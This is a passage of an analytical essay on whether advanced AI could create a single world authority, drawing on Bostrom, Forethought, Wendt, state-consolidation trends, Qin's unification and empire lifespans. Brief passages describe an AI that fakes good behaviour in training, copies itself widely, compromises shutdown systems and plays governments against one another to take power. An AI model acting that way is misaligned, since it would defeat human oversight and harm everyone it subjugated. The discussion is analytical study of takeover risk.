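# Stability and Legitimacy of a Single World Authority Formed Through AI

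## What a single world authority is and how AI could create one

A single world authority is a decision-maker that nobody in the world can overrule or remove. None has ever existed, though people have proposed one since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea from Dante to Albert Einstein. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that mankind needed one emperor, on the model of Rome, to settle the quarrels of its kings. In 1946, Einstein wanted a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, under a constitution that nations would approve. Advanced AI could create a single authority even if nobody had planned one. Whoever first builds machines that do every kind of work at least as well and as cheaply as people might get so far ahead of everyone else in wealth and weapons that no one could resist.

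The broadest word for such an order is *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word for any world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

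Some of Bostrom's examples are familiar, such as a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but others look nothing like a government. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if no one could thwart its plans, and so would a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the cultures together as the agency. He also imagined a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can detect and punish cheats, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. If the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated action across the world, Bostrom calls the result a singleton too, even though it has no leader.

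This stretches the word "agency", since no one could amend such a code in an emergency or order an exception to it. The AI scenarios all concern singletons with someone or something in charge, though even these need not intervene much. Bostrom's machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and its subjects might hardly notice it from day to day, but its capabilities would still make it a singleton.

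### World states, empires and great powers

A world state is a narrower concept than a singleton. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as a "global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence". Under this definition, a tyrant with an unbeatable army of drones but no recognised right to rule would head a singleton but not a world state. A world government can also fail to be a singleton. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach, and a world state that a coup could topple would also fail his test. Most writers who discuss world government mean something still more specific. The legal scholar Richard Falk says it requires at least the compulsory settlement of disputes by law, the complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the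 means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership.

Empires have usually had neighbours they could not conquer, as Rome had Persia. An empire becomes a singleton only when no independent states remain outside it, an outcome Kant feared and called universal monarchy. Such an empire could still leave much of local life alone. Dante's emperor, for example, would have kept kings "contentedly within the borders of their kingdoms".

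A dominant great power is harder to classify, but one that can win most wars and cannot keep others from arming is not a singleton. The United States alone had atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It could have destroyed a great deal, but ruling the world would have required much more. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* argues that domination may require much more than the threat of destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

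Today's global governance is not a single world authority. The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter uses the term "global governance" for collective regulation "without coercion", and she describes networks of regulators, judges and legislators who work with their foreign counterparts. These networks have no agency above them that could compel a reluctant major power.

Suppose states set up a treaty body to enforce a single rule. Its inspectors can shut down any data centre training AI above a certain size, and no state can stop them. If the body cannot levy a tax, move a border or end a conventional war, it lacks the second of Bostrom's powers and is not a singleton. But if its enforcement machinery could just as easily collect taxes, and only its charter forbids this, it resembles Bostrom's unobtrusive machine, a singleton that chooses not to use all its power. Whether it is a singleton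 therefore depends on what the inspectors could do if they ignored the charter, which outsiders may find hard to tell. If the rule were instead that no one else may use organised force, the body would have Wendt's monopoly, provided its force was legitimate. It would then be a world state with no legislature, so it would still not be a world government in Falk's sense.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

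Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, makes the most explicit argument that AI could produce such an authority. It argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government in fact, without anyone having voted for one. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The note also considers other outcomes, in which AI runs into bottlenecks while rivals catch up, a misaligned AI takes over, or governments agree on a global response. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a forum copy of the same note, adds a future in which society slowly goes badly wrong.

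The argument begins with control over the AI's goals. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or overseers intend. Developers write these goals into a document called a constitution or model specification. Forethought thinks the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say on unclear passages and on any changes. The board would then control the AGI and the systems the project builds afterwards. This assumes that alignment works, since otherwise the AI would act on its own goals. It also assumes that no legislature or court writes or vetoes the document, and that the board has in practice the control it has on paper. For example, an engineer who had secretly trained the AI to obey him would hold the power instead of the board.

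The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and each generation builds a better successor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues for this from growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements after training add roughly another factor of three. Multiplied together, these gains improve the best models as if computing power alone rose more than thirtyfold a year. Developers can also run a growing number of copies, so the total thinking done by AI grows over 500 times faster than the total done by people. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share.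 Once AI contributes as much as humans do, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under ten years.

That conclusion depends on the trends continuing up to and past the point where AI matches human researchers, and on extra thinking producing extra technology. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, cites researchers' own estimates that AI makes them about two to four times as productive, but notes that the reports behind those numbers come with strong warnings about relying on them. A one-off doubling of productivity also differs from a self-reinforcing loop. Sceptics discussed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum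 and Dung, 2026) add that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. For Forethought's purpose, growth must not only be fast but also last and stay inside the project, because a project that has to buy its chips, power and robots gives its suppliers leverage over it.

If growth is fast, sustained and concentrated enough, the project gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought suggests that the project could then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, keep anyone else from building superintelligence and claim the resources of space.

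There may also be a route without force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that once machines supply the labour, output can buy more labour, which makes more output, so that the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. In the simplest version, output at time *t* is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size for ever. Here the larger one grows faster. Suppose a leader begins with 60 per cent of world output and does not trade with the rest. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, everyone else's has grown two and a half times, and the leader's share has reached 86 per cent. A country that begins with less than half gets no such benefit, because the others can trade as a single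 bloc and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and by Forethought's estimate a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world could lose its lead if others copied its technology. Its firms would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and buyers would learn from what they bought. Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent this. It says a bloc of allies might make that effort by extending today's export controls on AI chips, or a small group might do so after a coup. RAND, a policy research organisation, reports that some analysts expect rivals to imitate and invest until an early lead disappears, while others think AGI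 might let a leader entrench itself permanently.

Some researchers also doubt the military route. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that advocates of a race assume some level of AI would dominate even the level just below it, making a close second worthless. They also argue that no developer can currently stop a determined state from stealing its models, and that rivals who expect subjugation have reason to sabotage or bomb data centres first. Theft would help less if the leader also owned most of the chips, since a stolen model needs hardware to run. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, but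 think either might take the risk if it saw the other's AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which is when an attack would matter most to Forethought's argument.

A project with an advantage over its rivals has to use it to become a world authority, because rivals left alone may catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the leader could make its position permanent by stopping every other AI programme by force. It could also publish its models or hand them to elected leaders. Forethought argues that the project would be making this choice on everyone's behalf. Forethought does not say how likely the world is to reach that point. It claims only that nobody can yet rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

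### Four scenarios

In a company project, the chief executive or the board makes the decisions, and the largest shareholders have influence over the board. Company projects are the starting point, since Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, knew of no frontier project run by a government or an international body in mid-2025. Forethought nevertheless considers a company the least likely of the human candidates to rule the world. A company's home government has far more hard power and can monitor or seize the company. Bostrom also lists milder controls, such as security clearances, export rules, officials stationed inside plants, and the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government put its own orders first. A company could rule the world only if its government were slow to act, dependent on the company or complicit.

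One government controls a national project, and in practice very few people may make the decisions. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. An American project would leave out 95.8 per cent of the world's population even if every American had an equal say. No higher authority at home can seize such a project, so resistance would have to come from other states, which could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they get a copy of the AI.

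In a coalition project, several governments decide together, and much depends on the voting rules. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a scheme in which the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Changes to the AI's goals would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. A coalition has more hard power than any of its members, may contain the whole supply chain for advanced chips and leaves fewer strong states outside. Outsiders would therefore find it the hardest kind of human project to resist, although it spreads decisions most widely.

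In the last scenario, a ruling AI makes its own decisions. People might give it authority on purpose, as with Bostrom's friendly machine, or it might take power because alignment failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an AI that fakes good behaviour in training and shows its real aims only after it has copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. An AI might also be more willing than a government to press its advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that an artificial system need not share much of what restrains humans here, such as their reluctance to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

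Forethought expects that if a private project were on the verge of AGI, the government would step in, probably in haste, and turn it into a national project.

Five more terms recur in arguments about what such an authority would be like. Stability is a high probability that an institution will last for a very long time. Anyone who claims it has to say which threats the institution would survive, since a regime that is safe from rebels may still fall to its own generals. Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the power to rule. Acceptance is people's belief that an authority has that right, whether or not it does. Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. Capture is control of an authority's decisions by a narrow interest while its official form stays in place. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar gave the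 example of an America that still holds elections, but in which biased AI systems run by large technology companies pick the candidates.

### Why anyone would want one

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, and that it could be good, bad or neutral. He says any singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but all of them end up worse off. Dante described the simplest case, in which two equal rulers have a dispute that neither can judge, so someone must stand above both.

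Bostrom's leading example is the arms race. Each state arms because the others might, and none can safely be the first to stop. The race is expensive even without a war, and a war with powerful enough weapons could end in extinction. He expects a similar contest in space. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that, without a singleton to restrain them, competing colonists would burn up resources that all could have shared. Bostrom also worries about evolution, because competition favours whatever traits spread, and there is no firm reason to think those traits will be worth having. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

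His remaining example is extreme inequality. A single state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technological advantage, for instance through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. A singleton that already existed could prevent this and share the benefits more evenly. But Bostrom concedes that the same event might create a singleton led by the winner. In Forethought's argument, AGI comes first and the world authority grows out of it. An authority formed this way could still end arms races and keep order in space, but it could not have stopped a small group from gaining a decisive advantage, because that is how it would have formed.

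## Is the world likely to come under one authority?

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main reason for believing it is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organisations, which would lead to a single authority if it continued. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to create, while wider use of cryptography could make central control harder. He also thinks a catastrophe could create demand for a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

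The word "eventually" makes the hypothesis easier to accept. Suppose a singleton has a one in a thousand chance of forming each year and, once formed, never falls. The chance that one exists after *t* years is 1 − 0.999^t, which passes one half after about 690 years and nine tenths after about 2,300. Someone can therefore consistently think a world authority very likely in the long run and unlikely this century. Both assumptions could be wrong, however. Every empire so far has fallen, and the yearly chance could fall close to zero if people settled beyond the reach of any ruler on Earth.

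### The long decline in the number of states

The argument from history is that independent political units have become fewer and larger for thousands of years, and that whatever caused this will continue until only one is left. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the number of independent units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them villages. He counted 193 in his own day.

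Carneiro thought that societies merged through war in places where the losers could not leave. In the Amazon, a defeated village could move to another patch of forest, so villages stayed small and independent. On the coast of Peru, farmland lay in short river valleys between desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, defeated villages had to stay and submit, so villages merged into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into kingdoms. Carneiro found the same pattern in the Nile Valley and the Valley of Mexico. This gives the second premise some support, since a defeated people today has no empty land to flee to. But Carneiro also thought that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If he is right, the remaining mergers would require conquest, and several of the remaining states have nuclear weapons.

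Forecasters have extended the trend in several ways. In the 1960s and 1970s Raoul Naroll studied the record of past empires, Louis Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire would keep growing exponentially, and Carneiro projected that the number of political units would fall to one. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) used data on 289 archaeological traditions and found that political integration had risen along a quadratic curve for 12,000 years.

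A plain count of states treats Luxembourg as the equal of China. To avoid this, Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" of states,

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

where A is the world's land area and Aᵢ is the area of each state. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, N is 3, so the land is as concentrated as if three equal states shared it. Taagepera measured areas in historical atlases covering 5,000 years. He found that N fell from something near a million to 24 in 1995, and that the best-fitting curve was

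N = 1300 e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. On this curve N halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800. Populations gave a slower decline and a looser fit. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, have since revised the dates. The table gives the first three forecasts as Taagepera reports them.

| Forecast | What it extends | Date of a single state |
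|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Record of past empires | Even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population, about 4000 combined |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number and size of the largest state | 3700 by area, 5000 by population, 4600 combined |
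| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration of archaeological traditions | Likely by 5000 |

The predicted dates differ by up to 2,800 years, although everyone was extending the same broad trend. Small changes in the measure or the curve shift the predicted date by centuries. Naroll also assumed that there would always be a state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years after his prediction. By 2005 Carneiro would say only that a world state, if it came, would take hundreds or maybe thousands of years.

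The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mainly because the European empires and later the Soviet Union broke up. Taagepera's effective number of states by area rose from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 24 in 1995. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because his trend curve gives about 33 for 1925 and 29 for 1995. The world was unusually concentrated in 1925 and had returned to near the trend by 1995.

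The population figures are stronger evidence against the forecast. The effective number measured by population had fallen to about 5 by AD 100 and has shown no lasting decline since. In 1995 it was 15, while the fitted curve gives about 6. Because the decline mostly ended 1,900 years ago, it gives little reason to expect unification in the next two or three thousand years.

The old causes of growth may also have stopped working. Taagepera points out that record-breaking empires often grew by claiming nearly empty land, such as the Asian steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Apart from Antarctica, none is left, so any state that grows now must take land from another or merge with it. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, commenting on Taagepera and Nemčok's book, adds that since 1945 states have largely accepted a norm against taking territory by force. Apart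 from a few mergers, no large state has grown much since then, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. Predicting whether consolidation will resume requires a theory of why states would give up their independence.

### Wendt's five stages

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) guessed that a world state would form within about a hundred years, though his argument for its inevitability does not depend on the date. The state could be quite loose, with national armies, local politics and no single person at the top, as long as it could make and enforce binding decisions about organised violence.

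Wendt starts from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority stands above states. Each state must therefore defend itself. A better weapon gives its owner an advantage, rivals copy it, and war becomes more destructive with each round. The political scientist Daniel Deudney had already argued that this growing destructiveness changes how large a state must be to protect its people. Artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and build larger territories, and nuclear missiles have now made those territories easy to destroy as well.

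Wendt thinks this danger is not enough to produce a world state. Two nuclear powers that can destroy each other may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if every state would be safer under a common power, each may distrust the others too much to disarm first.

So Wendt adds a second premise, that people and groups want recognition. They want others to accept them as independent persons with rights, whom no one may simply use or kill. People who lack recognition will struggle for it, and holding them down by force takes a lot of resources. Like the philosopher Hegel, Wendt thinks this arrangement fails to satisfy even the master, who gets little from the respect of someone he regards as worthless. The third premise is that every arrangement short of a world state leaves somebody's recognition insecure and therefore cannot last. Wendt works through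 four such arrangements before reaching the fifth, the world state.

In a *system of states*, governments see each other as enemies without rights. Strong states conquer weak ones, and a run of conquests could unite the world by force. Wendt thinks such an empire would break up unless it recognised its subjects. States of equal strength wear each other down until they agree to let each other exist. Wendt regards this process as a stylised version of what led to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

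The result is a *society of states*, whose members accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars over territory and advantage. Better weapons make these wars more expensive. Citizens also have less reason to die in them, because their country is in no danger of disappearing. Wendt expects citizens to press their leaders until governments stop using war as a tool of policy.

That produces a *world society*, in which states settle disputes peacefully but have not promised to defend each other. If a revolution brought a violent government to power somewhere, its neighbours could not count on help. Wendt imagines states A and B at peace, and a state C that threatens only B. A still has a reason to defend B, because if C won, A would have an enemy on a border that had been safe. States that recognise this reason form permanent alliances and outlast those that do not.

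The fourth stage is *collective security', in which all members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The last is the *world state*, which can compel its members to do what they previously did by choice. Wendt accepts that the world may slip back a stage at any time, but he expects it to advance again because the earlier stages are unstable too.

### From collective security to a world state

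Wendt calls this last step the most difficult in his argument. Kant stopped before it and settled for a voluntary federation. If states already protect each other, it is unclear why they would want anything more.

Wendt answers that voluntary protection is never secure. A member could withdraw and arm itself for an attack. Even a loyal member keeps the right to decide one day that the lives of foreigners no longer count. Collective security is therefore unstable, but it could just as well collapse into war, so Wendt needs reasons to expect states to move toward a binding duty of mutual defense instead. One is the memory of past wars, which helped to unite Western Europe. Another is embarrassment, since states that already defend each other would have trouble explaining why they refuse to make the duty binding. The reason he considers crucial is that people want recognition as an enforceable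 right, and will keep pressing for it as long as it depends on someone's goodwill.

Great powers have the least to gain from a world authority, since they can already protect themselves and treat others as they like. Wendt replies that as weapons spread, small states and groups (he mentions North Korea and al-Qaeda) will be able to do more damage, and middling states will combine into new great powers. The strong will then find it better to accept a common law than to live with these threats.

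Wendt's answer to the realists weakens his explanation of why states would surrender their sovereignty. Realists, who hold that states mainly pursue their own power and security, object that collective security fails against a serious aggressor because each member leaves the fighting to the rest. Wendt replies that by the fourth stage states identify with one another and no longer calculate so selfishly. But states that close would have little reason to fear a change of heart, and so little reason to surrender their sovereignty. If the fear is realistic, the states are still selfish enough for the realists to be right, and the likely result is a return to war.

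The great powers also have more choices than Wendt allows. They can keep dangerous weapons from others, build defences or police weaker states themselves, and since 1945 they have done some of each. A world state also doesn't remove the original problem, because it could withdraw recognition from some of its own subjects, and there would be no higher authority to object. Wendt expects a world state founded on equal recognition to keep granting it. If he is right, the states of the fourth stage might also keep recognising each other without a world state.

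His best real example is the European Union, which he described in 2003 as already not far from a regional version of what he had in mind. Its members have kept their armies and their right to leave, and Britain left in 2020. Two decades in one region cannot settle an argument about what will happen over centuries, but they give little support to its hardest step.

Wendt explains the new states that have appeared since 1945 by arguing that colonial peoples broke away because their empires did not recognise them, and that only people who have sovereignty can freely agree to share it. That may be true, but it means that both mergers and break-ups count in the theory's favour. Since Wendt also treats any setback as temporary, little that happens in a single century could count against it. He suggests checking the theory against computer simulations, the histories of existing states and the long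 decline in the number of political units. He cites Carneiro's figures for that decline, so part of his evidence is the trend the theory was supposed to explain.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's violation of the constructivist project*, objects that Wendt leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt was a leading constructivist, meaning that he traced the interests and hostilities of states to shared ideas, which people can change. Shannon thinks very little except death is beyond the power of free will and social construction. If people make the international order, they can also keep it divided among many states.

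Wendt answered this kind of charge in his original article, where he compares the world system to an embryo, which develops towards an adult form without aiming at it. He says that people choose the route and speed of that development, and that nothing forces any particular decision. They lose the freedom to make war, but gain the ability to act together in ways that anarchy rules out.

This leaves people free to choose how and when a world state arrives, but Shannon asks whether it must arrive at all. It would be inevitable only if the desire for recognition eventually overcame every attachment and fear that keeps states separate. Wendt claims only that this desire ranks alongside the desire for physical security, and he admits that people often put their safety first. His premises therefore support a tendency towards a world state, but other forces could hold it back indefinitely.

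### Why rivals should block a world ruler, and why they often fail

The main argument against the world coming under one authority is the balance of power. States want to survive, and a state strong enough to dominate the rest threatens them all. The others therefore form alliances against it or build up their own strength, often by copying whatever made the leader strong. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought this had happened in every century we know of. Robert Gilpin described a second limit, the rising cost of expansion. An army grows weaker the farther it marches from home, and conquered people are expensive to govern.

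Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that nearly all the evidence that states balance against a rising power came from modern Europe. With their co-authors, they examined eight other cases, including Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and the Americas before and after Columbus. One state repeatedly came to dominate its region. According to a blog review, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the book concludes that balancing played a part only about half the time.

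Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why threatened states fail to stop a rising power. Each state hopes that the others will pay for its defence. States may not know which rival is the most dangerous, and an alliance against one can help another rise. A rising power can also buy off some of its opponents with a share of the gains. Copying its reforms is hard, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it.

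These cases fall well short of a world authority. A region counts as dominated in them once one state controls the foreign policy of most of the others, so Rome qualifies even though it never conquered the Parthians. But in one respect the whole world is less protected against domination than a region. The European balance survived partly because new powers, notably Russia and the United States, came in from the edges to oppose whichever state was strongest at the centre. If one state dominated the whole world, there would be no outside power to oppose it.

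China is the clearest case of balancing that failed completely. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with the European states of AD 1495 to 1815. Both groups fought constantly, made alliances and built up governments. For three centuries every Chinese state that tried to dominate the rest failed, until Qin conquered all the others.

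Qin was one of the weaker great powers until it began to reorganise itself for war in 356 BC. It extended its administration to individual households, granted land to encourage farming, imposed heavy taxes and introduced universal conscription. Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51. Its targets formed an alliance in response only eight times. The six other leading states were also attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars.

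Qin was skilled at keeping its rivals apart. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. He accepted, but Qin gave him only 6 li. In 247 BC a joint army under a single general defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted his king's throne. The king dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed again. Qin also killed captured armies so that the losers could not recover. By 257 BC it held about half the territory in the state system.

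European rulers had similar ambitions, but they relied on mercenaries and paid for their wars by borrowing heavily and selling government offices. France and the Habsburgs were often close to bankruptcy, and neither could hold much of what it conquered. Revolutionary France introduced conscription, national taxation and direct rule, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to repeating Qin's success. Hui thinks he failed partly because his methods were new and alarmed everyone at once, whereas Qin's reforms were familiar and for decades it could plausibly claim to be catching up. The states Napoleon conquered also had weak administrations, so he could not take them over as working provinces.

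Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and Hui warns against turning them into a rule. But the cases undermine Waltz's confidence that rivals will always stop a would-be ruler in time. For most of a century, Qin's rivals could have stopped it, but by the time they all recognised the danger, most were too weak to act.

### What AI changes

Forecasts that extend the trend are of little use for judging AI's effect, because they average over thousands of years. But Taagepera's record does contain sudden shifts. One came between 650 and 500 BC, as the new Persian Empire learned to govern distant provinces through relay messengers and appointed governors. The effective number of states by area had never been below 8,000 before then, and it never rose above 1,300 afterwards. AI that could run an administration anywhere might cause another such shift. A proportional fall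 from the 1995 level would still leave the equivalent of four states of equal area.

Wendt's route depends on generations of people learning from wars and pressing their leaders for change, so it would have little time to work if AI improved very quickly. AI could also strengthen his argument about the great powers. If small states and groups get dangerous AI soon after the great powers do, the great powers have more reason to accept a common authority. If small states and groups do not get it soon, AI could weaken his argument, because the leading power may have little to fear from anyone.

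Whether the world comes under one authority also depends a lot on how fast rivals can copy the leader. Qin's rivals did so too late. Forethought expects buyers of AI services to learn from what they buy, but a project that wanted to rule the world could keep its best system to itself and stop selling the access that helps others learn.

A lead is worth more when progress speeds up, and Epoch AI has found signs that it is. Even then, a short lead might not be enough. At ten times the normal pace, roughly what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, less than the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

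The danger is greater if growth keeps speeding up. In Forethought's simple growth formula, output rises towards infinity at some date T. No real economy could do that, but it might follow the curve for a while. If a follower is on the same curve three months behind, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of

(m + 3) / m

where m is the number of months left before T. A year before T, the leader is 25 per cent ahead. With three months left it has twice the follower's output, and with one month left, four times. So a short lead could become decisive without getting any longer, provided that growth does not run into limits first. Those limits may come early, since factories and power stations take time to build.

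If growth followed such a curve for a while, governments that waited for clear proof of a dangerous lead might have only months to respond, whereas Qin's rivals had decades.

AI could also remove some of the warning signs that normally lead rivals to unite. Napoleon's neighbours could see his armies coming, but an AI project's lead may look like commercial success until late, much as Qin's reforms looked like recovery. If the project then disarmed its rivals through cyberattacks or outgrew them economically, as Forethought thinks possible, there might never be an invasion for them to unite against. AI officials and police could reduce the cost of governing conquered territory, which Gilpin saw as a limit on every empire.

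In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect rivals to act before a single authority could form. They argue that a state which tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect others to sabotage the attempt, by methods ranging from covert interference with model training to bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the leading powers are already in this position.

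Sabotage needs no alliance, so it would avoid one common cause of balancing failure. A single capable rival could do it, although each might still hope that another would take the risk. The rival would have to notice the attempt in time, reach the right computers, do lasting damage and accept the danger of war with a nuclear power. Mutual assured destruction is less demanding, since a state needs only to survive an attack that everyone can see and then retaliate. A state that waits to retaliate against superintelligence may lose the ability to do so. The faster AI improves, the earlier rivals would have to strike and the weaker their evidence would be.

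A national project's success depends mainly on whether its lead grows faster than other states can react. Nuclear weapons and the threat of sabotage make success doubtful while the lead is small, but neither would reliably stop the project if growth becomes explosive. A company project would face the same foreign threats, because rival states would treat its lead as its country's, and it would first have to keep its own government from stopping it.

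A coalition project comes closest to the peaceful union Wendt describes. It could also turn potential saboteurs into members, which would remove much of the resistance a single country would meet. However, Carneiro's remark that societies never give up sovereignty voluntarily applies fully to a coalition, and one that left out China or the United States would still face a rival able to attack its data centres.

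A ruling AI that had copied itself onto computers in many countries would be much harder to sabotage than a project with a few large data centres. Every government would have reason to join the others against it, but it could offer each one help against the rest. In ancient China, the king of Chu accepted a worse offer when he broke his alliance with Qi in return for land that Qin promised and then refused to hand over.

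## How long such an authority could last

Whoever won control of the world would still have to keep it, and rulers of large territories have seldom kept them for long. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used Taagepera's dates for 41 empires between about 3000 BC and AD 600. Their mean life, as Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports, was 220 years. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted about a thousand years, and the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia about thirty. Arbesman found that the share of empires still standing after *t* years roughly followed the curve

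S(t) = e^(−t/220)

This curve results when empires have the same risk of ending in every year of their existence, here about 0.45 per cent. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and found a curve of the same shape, with a mean lifespan of 298 years.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) finds that a state's risk of ending does depend on its age. In two databases of premodern societies, the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The databases cover 324 states and 291 polities, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A sample of 41 could easily miss such a pattern, but Ciliberti's finding of constant risk across 168 empires is harder to dismiss. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also finds a constant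 risk, in a different set of civilisations.

The studies may disagree partly because they count different events as an end. Ciliberti counts Rome as continuous through every change of dynasty but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. Scheffer and colleagues count anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government and writing as an end. A world authority might likewise outlive many sets of leaders, or keep its name while its goals changed completely.

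On Arbesman's figures, about 1 per cent of regimes would survive a thousand years. Those who think AI could stabilise a world authority have much longer periods in mind. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.00007 per cent, some 6,500 times lower than the historical figure.

| Mean life | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
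|---|---|---|---|
| 220 years (Arbesman) | 0.45% | 1.1% | Practically zero |
| 298 years (Ciliberti) | 0.34% | 3.5% | Practically zero |
| 220,000 years | 0.00045% | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| 1.44 million years | 0.00007% | 99.9% | 50% |

Even if 99.9 per cent of the historical risk were removed, as in the third row, a regime would be no more likely to last a million years than an ancient empire was to last a thousand.

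Even if some causes of collapse were removed entirely, the remaining ones would still limit how long an authority lasts. If four causes contributed equally to the historical risk, removing one would raise the mean lifespan from 220 years to 293. Removing three, such as invasion, mutiny and the death of leaders, would raise it to 880 years.

A first century without collapse would also be weak evidence that the authority will last. An observer might initially think a new authority equally likely to be an ordinary regime, with a mean life of 220 years, or one that will practically never fall. An ordinary regime has a 63 per cent chance of surviving its first hundred years, so after that century the observer should raise the probability of the near-permanent kind only from 50 to 61 per cent. The evidence is weaker still if Scheffer and colleagues are right that young states are safer.

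### Why states have fallen

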